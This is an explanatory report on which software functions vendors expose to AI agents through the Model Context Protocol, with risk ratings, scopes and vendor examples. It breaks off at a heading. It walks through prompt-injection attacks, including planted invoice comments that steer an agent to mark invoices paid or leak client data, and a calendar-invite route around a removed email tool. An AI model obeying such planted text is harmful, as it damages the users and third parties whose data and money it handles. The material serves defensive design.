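# Which software functions vendors should expose to AI agents and which they should withhold

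## What does it mean to expose a function to an agent?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools. A tool is a function that other software offers the agent, with a name, a description and defined inputs. A tool might search a mailbox, issue a refund or delete a database. The vendor is the company whose software the agent calls. A vendor exposes a function to agents when it publishes that function as a tool. A model that the vendor did not build can then run the function for a person the vendor cannot see.

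Tools separate an agent from a chatbot. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes the older pattern, in which the model suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out by opening the calendar, finding the document and creating the ticket. With tools, the agent does these things itself. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, uses the term "action space" for everything an agent can do, and argues that the tools define it. Tools determine what an agent can access or change, while how well it plans depends mostly on the model and how long it runs unsupervised depends on how someone has configured it.

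Agents already account for a sizeable share of some vendors' traffic. At Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, agents make nearly 20% of the interactive queries each month, according to a company director quoted in July by the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026).

### A common standard

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the most common open standard by which agents discover and call tools. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created it at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Anthropic released it in November 2024 to reduce duplicated work. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explained that every new data source needed its own custom connection. Linking five assistants to twenty business applications could therefore require a hundred separate connections. With a shared protocol, each vendor writes one program that offers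 its tools, and any assistant that supports the protocol can use them.

Anthropic's competitors adopted MCP, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it by the time of Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). In December 2025, Anthropic donated the protocol to a fund under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source projects. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), described MCP as the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services, but added that it had spread faster than its security model had developed. The current version dates from July 28, 2026. In November, the maintainers announced on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that they plan to release the next version on March 30, 2027.

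### Who controls what

In an invented example, a vendor named Billwright sells invoicing software. It runs an MCP server, the program that offers Billwright's tools. A server can be a remote service or a small program on the user's own laptop. The bookkeeper at a design studio, one of Billwright's customers, works in a chat application. That application is the host, which runs the model and forwards the model's tool calls to servers. The studio is the deployer because it connected the agent to Billwright and gave it credentials.

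| Party | In the example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor, through its server | Billwright | Which tools exist, what inputs they take, what the code behind them does, which credentials it accepts |
| Host | The chat application | Which servers the model can reach, what text the model sees, when to ask the user for approval |
| Model | The language model inside the host | Which tool to call, with what inputs, in what order |
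| Deployer | The design studio | Which servers to connect, how much the credentials permit |

The host sits between the bookkeeper and Billwright's server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing consent and keeps the full conversation there; a server should not be able to read all of it or see into other servers. This protects the studio, since Billwright does not learn what else the bookkeeper has discussed with the assistant. It also means that Billwright's server receives only the name of a tool, some inputs and a credential. Nothing in that message proves that the bookkeeper asked for the action, or is even at her desk.

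Billwright also cannot rely on the host to have checked. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls, but it only recommends that the host's side ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and show the inputs before sending them. The protocol's own documentation, which the NSA quotes, states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". A vendor can therefore be sure only of the controls in the first row of the table.

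### One call from start to finish

The bookkeeper types a request: send a reminder to everyone whose invoice is more than thirty days late.

The host first has to know what Billwright offers. It sends the server a message named `tools/list`, and the server returns its tool definitions. One of them might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "send_reminder",
  "description": "Email a payment reminder for one unpaid invoice to the customer on record.",
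  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "invoice_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Invoice number, for example INV-2041"
      },
      "note": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Optional sentence to add to the email"
      }
    },
    "required": ["invoice_id"]
  }
}
```

A definition can also include annotations, labels that a server uses to mark a tool as, for example, read-only or destructive. The host puts the definitions into the model's context, the text the model works from.

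This definition has no field for an email address. Billwright's code looks the address up, so the model can choose the invoice and add a sentence but cannot send the email to a stranger. `execute_sql`, an example tool in the Model Context Protocol specification, accepts a region and any database query. Although each counts as one tool on a list, `execute_sql` can open up as much of the database as the permissions behind it allow. The vendor therefore decides both whether to expose a function and which parts of it the model gets to fill in.

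The model has to find the late invoices before it can follow up on them, so it now chooses another of Billwright's tools, `list_invoices`, and writes inputs that limit the search to unpaid invoices more than thirty days overdue. So far the model has only produced structured text, and nothing has happened in Billwright's system. The host reads that text, shows it to the bookkeeper if its settings require approval, and sends it to the server as a `tools/call` message with the studio's credential.

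The server checks the credential and the inputs, then runs ordinary code against Billwright's database and returns eleven invoices. The host passes them to the model, which calls `send_reminder` once for each invoice, and the server handles each call the same way. The protocol has had no sessions since its July 2026 version, so if a later call depends on an earlier one, the model has to pass the connecting detail, here the invoice number, as an input. The specification advises servers to check the caller's authorization every time they receive an identifier that links calls. This matters because a model can mistype or make up an invoice number, which may match another firm's invoice.

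If a call contains a mistake, such as a date in the wrong format, the server returns an error that explains it. The host should pass the error to the model so that it can correct the input and try again. A server can also require an answer from the user before it proceeds, which is called elicitation in the protocol. The host then puts the question to the bookkeeper and repeats the call with her answer.

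### Credentials and token scope

The credential in the example is usually an access token, a string of characters that the host sends with each request. In a one-time setup, the host opens a browser window, the studio's bookkeeper logs in to Billwright and approves the connection, and Billwright's authorization server issues the token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a server to reject any token that is invalid or was not issued for that server.

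Each token has a scope, the set of actions and data that it permits. Billwright might define one scope for reading invoices, one for sending reminders and another for cancelling invoices. If the studio's token covers only the first two and the model tries to cancel an invoice, the server returns a "403 Forbidden" response that identifies the missing scope. The model may never try, since a server can leave out of its tool list any function the token does not cover. Security engineers call the practice of granting only the access a task needs "least privilege".

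An agent's permissions are hard to settle in advance. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), observes that agents' tasks may run for a long time, cross several systems and need more privileges as new information turns up. MCP handles this with "step-up" authorization, in which the host responds to a refusal by requesting a broader token. The host asks for the old scopes along with the new one so that earlier permissions are not lost. An agent's permissions therefore tend to widen as it works, unless someone trims them.

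Authorization is also optional in MCP. A server that runs on the user's own machine typically skips the login and uses a key already stored there, with all of that key's permissions. The NSA reports that many implementations omit authentication. It cites the MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting service, as an example of overly broad scope, because users gave tools blanket permission to act for them in both private and public repositories.

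Even a narrow, carefully chosen scope specifies only what a credential may do, not whether the user wanted a particular action this time.

### Prompt injection

That gap matters because language models cannot reliably separate the instructions they should follow from the text they should only read. The bookkeeper's request, the tool definitions, and every result a server returns all reach the model as text. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by planting text in content the agent will read, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction.

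Suppose Billwright lets customers attach comments to invoices, and one customer writes that any assistant handling the account should mark the invoice as paid. When the bookkeeper asks for a list of late payers, the model reads the comment along with the rest of the invoice and, if the trick works, calls the tool that marks invoices as paid. The customer has no credential for the studio's account, but the agent supplies the studio's own, and the server receives a valid token and well-formed inputs.

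Stein separates two conditions for such an attack. The agent must come across the planted text, which is more likely if it browses the open web or uses other general-purpose tools, and it must have a tool to act on it. Vendors have more control over the second condition. If Billwright offers no tool for marking invoices as paid, or the studio's token does not cover that tool, the comment has no effect by that route.

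### Neither a person nor a script

Vendors built their older interfaces for two kinds of caller, and an agent is a poor fit for the assumptions behind both.

A person working through a screen can see which customer she has open and notice any red buttons or warnings. She also works slowly enough that a mistake usually comes to light after one or two invoices. A script, which uses a programming interface, has no judgement, but a developer has read the documentation, chosen in advance which functions it will call, and tested the result. The script then does the same thing every time.

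An agent decides how to use a function based on its own reading of the task. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* illustrates this with a weather function. Ordinary software that calls it for New York fetches the weather in exactly the same way each time. An agent whose user asks whether to bring an umbrella might call the function, answer from general knowledge, or first ask where the user is. It may also call the wrong tool, or the right tool with the wrong inputs. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model or a user also chooses the order of calls at run time, so the order appears nowhere in the source code. An engineer could read all the code behind Billwright's tools and still not know which combinations of calls will occur.

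The agent makes these choices almost as fast as a script runs. Suppose the bookkeeper asks it to clear out the duplicate invoices from March. Several of the studio's clients pay a fixed monthly fee in two equal installments, so their two invoices look identical. A person doing the job by hand would probably stop on recognizing one of these clients. A developer writing a script would have had to define "duplicate" and might have tested the definition on sample data. The agent can choose a plausible but wrong definition and cancel sixty valid invoices before anyone checks.

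A vendor therefore cannot simply republish its existing programming interface as a set of tools. Anthropic lists this among the common errors it has seen, mainly because such tools work badly for agents. It is also less safe, because some of the protection in older interfaces lay outside the function, in on-screen warnings or the developer's testing, and a tool that wraps only the function has neither.

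### The surfaces of one function

The same function can usually be used in several ways. Billwright's customers can cancel an invoice on the website, and their developers can do it by sending a request from their own code to the ordinary programming interface, or API. Billwright may also publish a command-line program that accepts typed instructions such as `billwright invoice cancel INV-2041`. The MCP server is the newest of these four options and the only one Billwright designed with agents in mind.

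An agent can reach the same software in several ways. Stein gives the example of ChatGPT and a user's Google Drive. ChatGPT can get in through a dedicated Google Drive tool, through a browser tool if the user provides login details, or through a tool that runs code if the user provides API tokens. The browser and code tools are general-purpose. If Billwright leaves `cancel_invoice` off its MCP server, an agent with a browser and the bookkeeper's password can still cancel an invoice through the website.

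## What makes a function dangerous when an agent can call it?

The studio loses the same invoice whether an agent cancels it through Billwright's MCP server or through its website. The danger depends on how often a call goes wrong and how much harm a wrong call does. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, likewise divides risk into likelihood and impact. Billwright has little influence over likelihood, because other companies choose the model and write its instructions. But it knows what its own functions do, so a vendor has to assess impact first.

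### The properties that decide the harm

A function is more dangerous when its effects are hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for a true undo: a full record of the earlier state exists, the caller can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A cancelled invoice meets all three if Billwright keeps the old version and has not yet told the client. A mistaken refund fails the second because the studio has to ask for its money back, and an email that the client has read fails the third.

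A vendor usually has to prepare to undo a call before it runs. Once a command has deleted a database, for example, nothing remains to rebuild the data from. *CoAgent* (2026) therefore proposes that each tool save what a reversal would need before it acts. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues more generally that only a change to the tool, not a cleverer agent, can make a finished action easier to undo.

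The amount that one call can affect matters as much. `cancel_invoice` takes one invoice number, so a wrong call cancels only one invoice. A version that accepted a filter, such as every invoice from March, could cancel hundreds. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) therefore grades each call together with its inputs, so a filtered deletion and an unfiltered one can get different grades even though both use the same tool.

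Other effects reach people or systems outside the account, where Billwright has no control. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) uses a seven-level scale of harm by agents that ranks any effect on an outsider above an irreversible deletion of the user's own files. Changes to permissions rank higher still. Creating an access key does no damage by itself, but someone can use the key long after the agent has stopped, and revoking it does not reverse what its holder did. A vendor should not adopt the scale's order unchanged, because it ignores the size of the harm and so ranks one stray email above the loss of a user's entire archive.

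Functions that only return data can also do harm, depending on how sensitive the data is. Clients' bank details are far more sensitive than invoice numbers. Secrets can also turn up in unexpected places. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a tool that fails and returns an error log containing access keys.

It also matters who bears the loss. If an agent deletes the studio's drafts, the loss falls on the business that chose to connect the agent. But the clients whose bank details an agent could expose never agreed to that risk, and the studio cannot accept it for them. Billwright therefore has good reason to be stricter about functions that can hurt clients.

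Models do not reliably weigh all this themselves. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on recorded agent tasks, changing one feature at a time, such as how many people an action would affect or whether anyone would review it first. Removing the review turned 52.3% of previously safe cases unsafe. The leading models acted unsafely in 5–7% of cases where a safe way to do the task existed, and in 27–40% of cases where none did and the right response was to stop or propose something else.

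Dangerous functions seem to be common among the tools available to agents but rarely called. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 MCP servers and put 115 in their most irreversible class, more than half of the tools that did more than read. Both counts are rough. Anthropic's own model classified the calls, and nearly half of them came from software engineering. Sufi's AI-assisted review of 148 of the tool labels matched only 75, and where it differed, it usually rated the tool as more dangerous.

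### Why reading and writing are not enough

How dangerous a function is depends on more than whether it reads or writes data. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, from the US standards agency NIST, also separates limited writing from unrestricted writing and trusted environments from untrusted ones. Letting agents read everything and write nothing would be the simplest policy, but it would block harmless writes, such as creating a draft invoice, and still let an agent retrieve every client's bank details, a disclosure that no backup can undo.

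A function that looks like a read may also change something. Database queries that begin with SELECT normally just fetch data, but Waghmare and Sufi warn that they can also call functions that do more. In their own review, they first classified a browser search tool as read-only because they overlooked an option to write the results to a file. MCP's read-only label can be wrong in the same way, since its accuracy depends on the server's author.

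Reading data also brings other people's text into the model's context. If `get_invoice` returns clients' comments, every call is an opportunity for prompt injection. Owiredu-Ashley's scale gives all 14 read-only tools in its test environment a score of zero. That score is reasonable for the direct damage the tools do, but it doesn't account for their role in prompt injection.

### The lethal trifecta

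In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned against giving an agent three things at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An attacker can then plant text in the untrusted content that makes the model fetch the private data and send it to the attacker.

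Billwright's small set of tools provides all three. Suppose a client of the studio adds a comment to his overdue invoice, telling any assistant to put the other clients' names and balances in his next reminder. The bookkeeper asks the agent to chase late payers. The model reads the comment, calls `list_invoices`, and copies the names and balances into the `note` field of `send_reminder`. Billwright's code then emails the note to the address on record for the client who wrote the comment. Removing the `note` field would prevent the agent from leaking data this way.

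The studio could easily reopen it by connecting a separate email tool. Billwright would then supply the private data and the untrusted comments, the email vendor would supply a way to send the data out, and neither company would see the whole chain. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol call the risk "a property of the session, not of any single server". Their example is `search_emails`, whose danger depends on which other tools the agent has. A single server can also supply everything an attacker needs, as Willison showed in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*.

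If an agent loses one function that can send data out, it may still leak the data through another. In one of Owiredu-Ashley's tests, a defence removed the email-sending tool from an agent running on GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model. The success rate of attacks, measured by whether an email went to the attacker, fell from 40% to zero. In one run, however, the agent had invited the attacker's address to a calendar event and put the message in the event.

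The trifecta covers only data theft. A comment that tricks the agent into marking an invoice as paid costs the studio money without any information leaving the account. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) also covers such changes. It advises that, without human approval or another reliable check, an agent should have no more than two of these in one session: untrusted inputs, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it filled this gap in his trifecta. He later objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrusted inputs and the ability to change things as safe. He considers that wrong even when the agent has no access to private data. Meta notes that the rule does not protect against an agent's ordinary mistakes.

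Waghmare and Sufi tested whether tracking the session helps. They replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs and counted where different policies would have required approval. A policy based on reading and writing would have required it for 18 of 29 identifiable attack actions. A policy that also required approval for calls that could send data out, once the agent had read some, would have covered all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it needed only nine more approvals, 1,904 instead of 1,895. All 11 additional attack actions were covered because the second policy treated fetching a web page as a possible way to send data out, since the requested address can itself carry data. The sample is small, but the second policy adds few enough approvals to be attractive.

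Hosts can apply such a policy better than vendors can, because only hosts see the whole session. Billwright can still reduce the risk from its own tools by returning fewer private fields, leaving out clients' comments unless the agent asks for them, and sending reminders with fixed wording.

### Narrow tools and general ones

The danger is easier to judge for a narrow tool such as `send_reminder`, because Billwright can work out in advance the most harm a call could do. A general tool that can run any database query or command, or control a browser, has no fixed set of effects, so the vendor has to rate it by the worst thing its permissions allow.

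Functions with high authority can often do the same tasks as ordinary ones. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) uses ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 test scenarios. Each scenario gives an agent three ordinary tools and three with far more authority, such as one that writes directly to the employee database without validation. Any of the six can complete the task, so the extra authority adds only risk.

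General tools are popular nonetheless. Stein found that they made up 14% of the tools on public MCP servers but 45% of downloads, though the data lean heavily towards software developers. They are useful because no vendor can predict every report a customer will want. Billwright could offer `run_query` under a database account that can read only a few harmless tables. The database would enforce that limit however the model worded its query, which is safer than searching the query for forbidden words.

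### Sorting Billwright's functions

The table rates twelve functions that Billwright might offer. A function is low risk if a mistake would be noticeable and fully reversible and would not reach outsiders. It is high risk if one wrong call can do lasting harm across the account, move money out or give someone new access. All other functions are medium risk.

| Function | Undo | Most that one call affects | Reaches outsiders | Access or sensitive data | Who mainly loses | Risk |
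|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `get_invoice` | No change to undo | One invoice | No | One client's details | Client | Low |
| `list_invoices` | No change to undo | 50 invoices | No | Names and amounts | Clients | Low |
| `create_draft` | Full | One draft | No | None | Studio | Low |
| `mark_as_paid` | Full, if someone notices | One invoice | No | None | Studio | Medium |
| `cancel_invoice` | Full, until the client hears | One invoice | Often | None | Studio | Medium |
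| `send_reminder` | None | One client | Yes | Whatever the note contains | Client, studio | Medium |
| `issue_refund` | Partial | One payment | Yes | None | Studio | High |
| `export_clients` | None after a leak | Every client | Through other tools | Contact and bank details | Clients | High |
| `change_payout_account` | Partial | All future income | Yes | Redirects money | Studio | High |
| `create_api_key` | Key only, not its use | Whole account | Yes | New credential | Studio, clients | High |
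| `delete_all_invoices` | None without a backup | Every invoice | No | None | Studio | High |
| `run_query` | Depends on the query | Whole database | Through other tools | Everything stored | Studio, clients | High |

If an agent uses `mark_as_paid` on an unpaid invoice, the change can be reversed, but it is still risky because the invoice disappears from the list of late payers, where someone could have noticed the mistake.

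IMDA describes a company, Dayos, that sorted its internal IT requests in a similar way, scoring each type by severity, reversibility and how realistic human review would be. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, proposes fixes for another 30% that an engineer must approve, and does not touch the remaining 10%, which include changes to permissions and security. Dayos lets the agent reset passwords automatically because resets are reversible. That seems lenient, since an impostor who obtains a reset can read whatever is in the account until someone reverses it.

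### Calculating the expected loss

The ratings ignore how often agents will call a function. A simple formula brings that in:

expected loss = calls × error rate × loss per error × share not recoverable

The figures below are illustrative and cover one month across all of Billwright's customers.

| Function | Calls | Error rate | Loss per error | Share not recoverable | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
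| `cancel_invoice`, no undo window | 10,000 | 0.5% | $400 | 60% | $12,000 |
| `cancel_invoice`, 30-day undo window | 10,000 | 0.5% | $400 | 5% | $1,000 |
| `send_reminder` | 10,000 | 0.5% | $5 | 100% | $250 |
| `change_payout_account` | 20 | 0.5% | $30,000 | 80% | $2,400 |

An undo window, during which the customer can reverse a cancellation, cuts the loss from cancellations to a twelfth. Repairs would add about $475 a month, assuming 47 or 48 restored invoices at $10 of staff time each. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) uses this repair cost to measure how consequential an action is.

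The window also works only for mistakes that someone notices in time. If customers caught half of the wrong cancellations within 30 days and lost 60% of the rest, about 30% would be unrecoverable and the expected loss would be $6,000.

An average can also hide rare, large losses. On these figures, the payout function goes wrong about once every ten months, and each error costs someone $24,000. Errors can come in batches, like the sixty valid invoices cancelled as "duplicates". Attacks do not fit the formula, because an attacker chooses which function to call and keeps trying until an attempt works. The calculation is useful for comparing designs for routine work, but Billwright should not use a low average to justify exposing `create_api_key`.

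### Hard cases

Sending a reminder to the wrong client is about the smallest mistake in the table, and $5 may be a fair average cost for it. But if the reminder mentions that another client is close to bankruptcy, the studio could lose both clients. The harm comes from the content of the message, which nobody can rate in advance if the model is free to write it. With fixed wording, the worst case is much closer to the average.

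Many harmless edits can add up to serious damage. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), 19 models each made 20 edits in a row to documents from 52 fields. Each edit had a counterpart that reversed it, so a perfect editor would have ended with the original document. For example, a model would split a non-profit's accounting ledger by type of expense and then merge it again. The three best models of the time corrupted 25% of the content on average, through sparse but severe errors that nothing flagged. Stronger models have appeared since, and the tested models mostly rewrote whole documents. A tool that changes one field of one invoice confines each error to that field.

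Even so, a bookkeeper who discovers in June that her books have been going wrong since March will find them hard to repair. Billwright could restore the March version, but in Waghmare and Sufi's tests on files, restoring an old copy also erased the correct changes that other people had made since. She needs a history of each record so she can reverse the bad edits one at a time, and a limit on how many edits an agent can make before someone checks them.

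## What do vendors and app directories allow today?

Vendors rarely publish a risk table like Billwright's, but many publish their tool lists, which show what functions they offer to agents. Stein catalogued 177,436 tools from public MCP servers that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026.

### A count of public tools

Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a public registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. Removing duplicates, servers with no stars from users, and entries that were not servers left 19,388. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, then sorted every tool on these servers into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people with degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model 81%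 of the time.

Stein estimated use from monthly downloads, which were available for 3,854 of the servers. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers from registered companies, such as PayPal, Stripe and Google, their share rose from 21% to 71%. However, much of that growth came from tools that operate a browser or a whole computer, such as those in Microsoft's Playwright server, so it does not show that companies have opened up more of their own products.

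Downloads are also an indirect measure of use. Stein counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, whether or not an agent ever calls that tool. The figures leave out servers that vendors host themselves, which need no download. The 65% therefore describes what developers install, and the share of agents' calls that change something could be quite different. If each tool is counted once, regardless of downloads, only 36% are action tools.

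Most action tools support medium-stakes work, such as systems administration. These ratings are based on a US survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people. Finance is the exception, with more action tools for high-stakes occupations than the overall pattern predicts. The number of public servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Many of the new tools handle cryptocurrency, where mistaken transfers are harder to reverse and regulators have less oversight.

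Outside finance, Stein found relatively few high-stakes functions on companies' official servers. Medical tools, for example, process images but do not authorise prescriptions. Vendors in these fields seem to be withholding the riskiest functions, although they may offer more on private servers that the study could not count.

### Read-only modes and risk tiers

Vendors commonly publish a broad set of tools and let the deployer switch some of them off. Supabase, a company that hosts databases, does this through options in its server's web address. Adding `read_only=true` disables eleven tools that change things and runs every query through a database account that can only read, so the database itself enforces the restriction. The `project_ref` option confines the agent to one project, and `features` selects among eight groups of tools, such as database, debugging and storage.

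Supabase recommends the read-only and single-project options and includes them in the address users copy from its dashboard. The address without them, which also appears in its setup instructions, lets an agent read and write in every project the user's login covers. A deployer in a hurry could easily use that address and give an agent the widest access.

Supabase groups its tools by topic, so the groups do little to fix this. The database group includes the harmless `list_tables` as well as `execute_sql`, which can delete a table unless read-only mode is on. Only the storage group is off by default, and Supabase says this is to keep the number of tools down.

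A server for Valkey, an open-source data store, instead sorts operations into tiers by how dangerous they are. According to AWS's *Guardrails and tracking usage*, agents can always use the read tier. The write tier lets them change data but blocks commands such as `FLUSHALL`, which erases the whole store. The admin tier, for high-impact operations, stays off until someone changes a setting on the server, and even then every call needs explicit confirmation. A deployer can therefore let an agent update records without letting it wipe them all, whereas Supabase's switch offers only read access or full access.

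bnerd's *Safety Modes* describes a stricter version, for a command-line program that manages cloud infrastructure. Its MCP server starts in read-only mode. The operator can add creating and updating with one flag, `--non-destructive`, or choose nominally full access with another, `--allow-writes`. Even then, deletions and key changes that need confirmation stay hidden unless the operator also adds `--allow-destructive`. In bnerd's own chat interface, a dialog asks the user before such a call runs. The MCP server cannot show that dialog, so bnerd leaves the tools off the list altogether, and the model never learns that they exist.

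This is a sensible default, since the vendor does not know whether anyone is watching. But bnerd does not apply the same caution to its other permission rules, which can allow a call, deny it, or ask the user first. On the MCP server, "ask" runs the call without asking, so an operator who moves a rule over from the chat interface will not get the prompt they may expect.

bnerd also makes the caller repeat the identifier of whatever it wants to delete. For a person, typing the name again is a chance to notice a mistake. A model fills in both fields itself, so the check catches a mismatch between them but not a model that has confidently picked the wrong target.

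### Rules an administrator can set

Flags and address options protect a company only if every employee who connects a server uses them. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* explains how an administrator can restrict tools for everyone at once with a deny policy, a rule that blocks an action even for users who otherwise have permission. The administrator can attach the policy to a project, a folder or the whole organisation. The example policy blocks every call to a tool that isn't labelled read-only, including any tool that Google's engineers forgot to label.

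Labels usually have much less force than this. *Best Practices*, from the customer-management software company Salesforce, warns that labels are "hints, not enforcement", because some applications ignore them. Google can enforce its labels because it runs both the servers and the access system that checks each call, which is also why its policy does not cover other companies' servers. The policy also cannot control Google's own Resource Manager server, because the permission check happens at the project level and that server works above it.

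Google's policies can also refer to a tool by name or to the application making the call, so an administrator could block only the dangerous tools instead of every write. This takes more upkeep, since a new dangerous tool would be allowed until someone added it to the rule.

Salesforce lets companies make a similar choice by connecting different servers. One only reads records, another creates and updates them, a third deletes them, and a fourth does everything. A company could give most staff the read-only server and connect the deletion server only for the few who clean up old data. Each call also runs with the permissions of the user who authorised the connection. This stops an agent from exceeding its user's access, but a manager who can delete every sales record can give an agent the same power.

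### Smaller lists of narrower tools

A vendor can also design fewer tools from the start. *Designing an MCP Server for AI Agents* (Pomeroy, 2026) describes how the security company SpecterOps did this for BloodHound, which maps the routes an attacker could take through an organisation's accounts and permissions. The team first planned to turn each function of its existing programming interface into a tool. When they watched an agent use the result, it was often unclear which tool the agent was supposed to choose.

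SpecterOps cut the server down to a couple of calls and then added tools where the agent struggled. One tool makes links to BloodHound's pages, which the agent would otherwise have had to piece together itself. The agent also tended to write its own queries in Cypher, a language for searching networks of connected records. Most were simple, such as finding who controls a given account, so SpecterOps built a tool for each common question and kept Cypher as a read-only fallback that returns a limited amount of data.

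Pomeroy wanted to make the server easier for agents to use, and he gives no error rates from before and after the changes. The changes probably also make it safer, because the model fills in fewer inputs and each call can do less. Salesforce administrators can do something similar with little code by using a "Named Query" to fix which records and fields a tool returns. Billwright could offer `list_late_payers`, which returns names and amounts, and many customers would then not need `run_query`.

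Tools can also do too much in one call. Salesforce gives the example of a single tool that creates a sales lead, scores it and assigns it to a salesperson, so the agent can't react to an intermediate result. The user can't intervene between steps either. If Billwright offered a `close_month` tool that cancelled duplicate invoices and then emailed every client, the bookkeeper could not check the cancellations before the emails went out. Salesforce suggests starting with slightly larger tools and splitting them if agents need finer control. That is reasonable for reading data, but vendors should give any step that can't be undone its own tool from the start.

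### What GitHub leaves out

GitHub's official MCP server shows what a large vendor withholds in practice, because GitHub's ordinary programming interface already lets developers automate nearly everything on the site. GitHub (2026) lists every tool in version 1.4.0 of the server, from June. None of them can do any of the following:

- delete a repository (a project's code and its history), transfer it to another owner, or switch it between private and public
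- delete a branch, which is a separate line of work within a repository
- add or remove collaborators
- change the protection rules that limit who can alter important branches
- set the secrets, such as passwords, that automated workflows use
- publish a release
- dismiss a security alert

An agent can still do a lot of damage through the server. It can delete files, push new code, merge a proposed change into the main code and start an automated workflow. All of these except starting workflows are on by default.

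GitHub doesn't explain the omissions, but most of them fit the reversibility and access tests in Billwright's table. Repositories keep old versions of files, so a developer can usually restore a deleted file or reverse a merge. Deleting the repository would also delete that history, and adding a collaborator would give another person access.

The agent can still get around some of these limits. It cannot make an existing repository public, but it can create a new public one and copy private code into it. If the project has a workflow that publishes releases, the agent can start that workflow, even though it cannot publish a release directly. Some functions may be missing only because GitHub has not built them yet. GitHub advertises the server as a way to "manage releases", but the server's release tools can only read them.

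GitHub lets deployers narrow the list further. A read-only mode removes every tool that writes, even one the deployer has requested by name. An optional "lockdown mode" deals with prompt injection. In public repositories, where anyone on the internet can post issues and comments, it hides from the agent those written by people who lack permission to change the code.

Since January, GitHub (2026) has also automatically hidden tools from users of its older classic access tokens. The server checks the token's scopes when it starts and removes any tool they do not permit. With newer fine-grained tokens, it shows every tool and refuses forbidden calls. Hiding tools keeps the model from attempting calls that will fail, but the classic scopes are too broad to add much safety. A single scope, `repo`, covers both `list_commits`, which reads a project's history, and `delete_file`. A deployer who wants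 only `list_commits` has to use read-only mode or choose the tools individually.

Choosing tools individually has become harder in one respect, because GitHub (2025) has been merging related ones. Creating, submitting and deleting a draft code review used to be separate tools but are now one, `pull_request_review_write`, whose `method` input selects the action. Merging tools leaves the model less to read. When GitHub merged its project-management tools the same way, it cut their definitions by about 23,000 tokens (the units in which models process text), or roughly half.

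The drawback is that a label or an on/off switch applies to the whole tool, so a deployer cannot let an agent write reviews without also letting it delete them. That hardly matters for a draft review. But a single `invoice_write` tool that could create, update and delete invoices would be a poor choice for Billwright, because the studio would have to allow deletion to get draft invoices.

### Credentials that permit too much

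Leaving out a dangerous tool does not help much if the remaining tools use a credential that permits everything. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examines how often this happens with databases. The researchers found 272 servers that work with SQL databases among 10,862 records of MCP servers in two public collections, and obtained the code for 254 of them.

For each server, they compared the database privileges required by the setup instructions with the operations they could find in the code. They sorted both into three levels: reading, changing data, and administering the database. For 207 of the 254 servers, or 81.5%, the instructions required a higher level than the code used. For 47, the instructions required full administrative control, yet 31 of those servers had code that only read and inserted records. One server's instructions recommended an all-powerful "superuser" account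 for a program that only read three tables describing the database. Separately, 46 of the servers had working credentials in their public files.

The 81.5% figure may be somewhat too high. Some servers run whatever query the model writes, and the comparison leaves out queries built at run time, so a server may need more privileges than are apparent from its code. The audit also covers instructions, not the privileges deployers actually granted. These limitations are less likely to account for the 31 servers, since inserting records should not require control of the entire database.

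Ma and colleagues then demonstrated the risk by giving an administrator's credential to a reporting server that only needed read access. Text planted in the agent's context led it to issue a command to delete a table of users' names and email addresses. Because the credential was valid, the database carried out the command and logged it as a normal administrative operation.

Ma and colleagues built a program that runs on the same machine as the database, identifies which server sent each query and blocks any query above the level assigned to that server. It added 28 microseconds to the average query and reduced the number of queries the system could handle by 13.6% at the median. An easier first step for many vendors is to give each server its own database account with only the privileges it needs, which Ma and colleagues call a strong baseline. Vendors write the setup instructions, and deployers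 will probably grant whatever privileges those instructions recommend.

### What directories require

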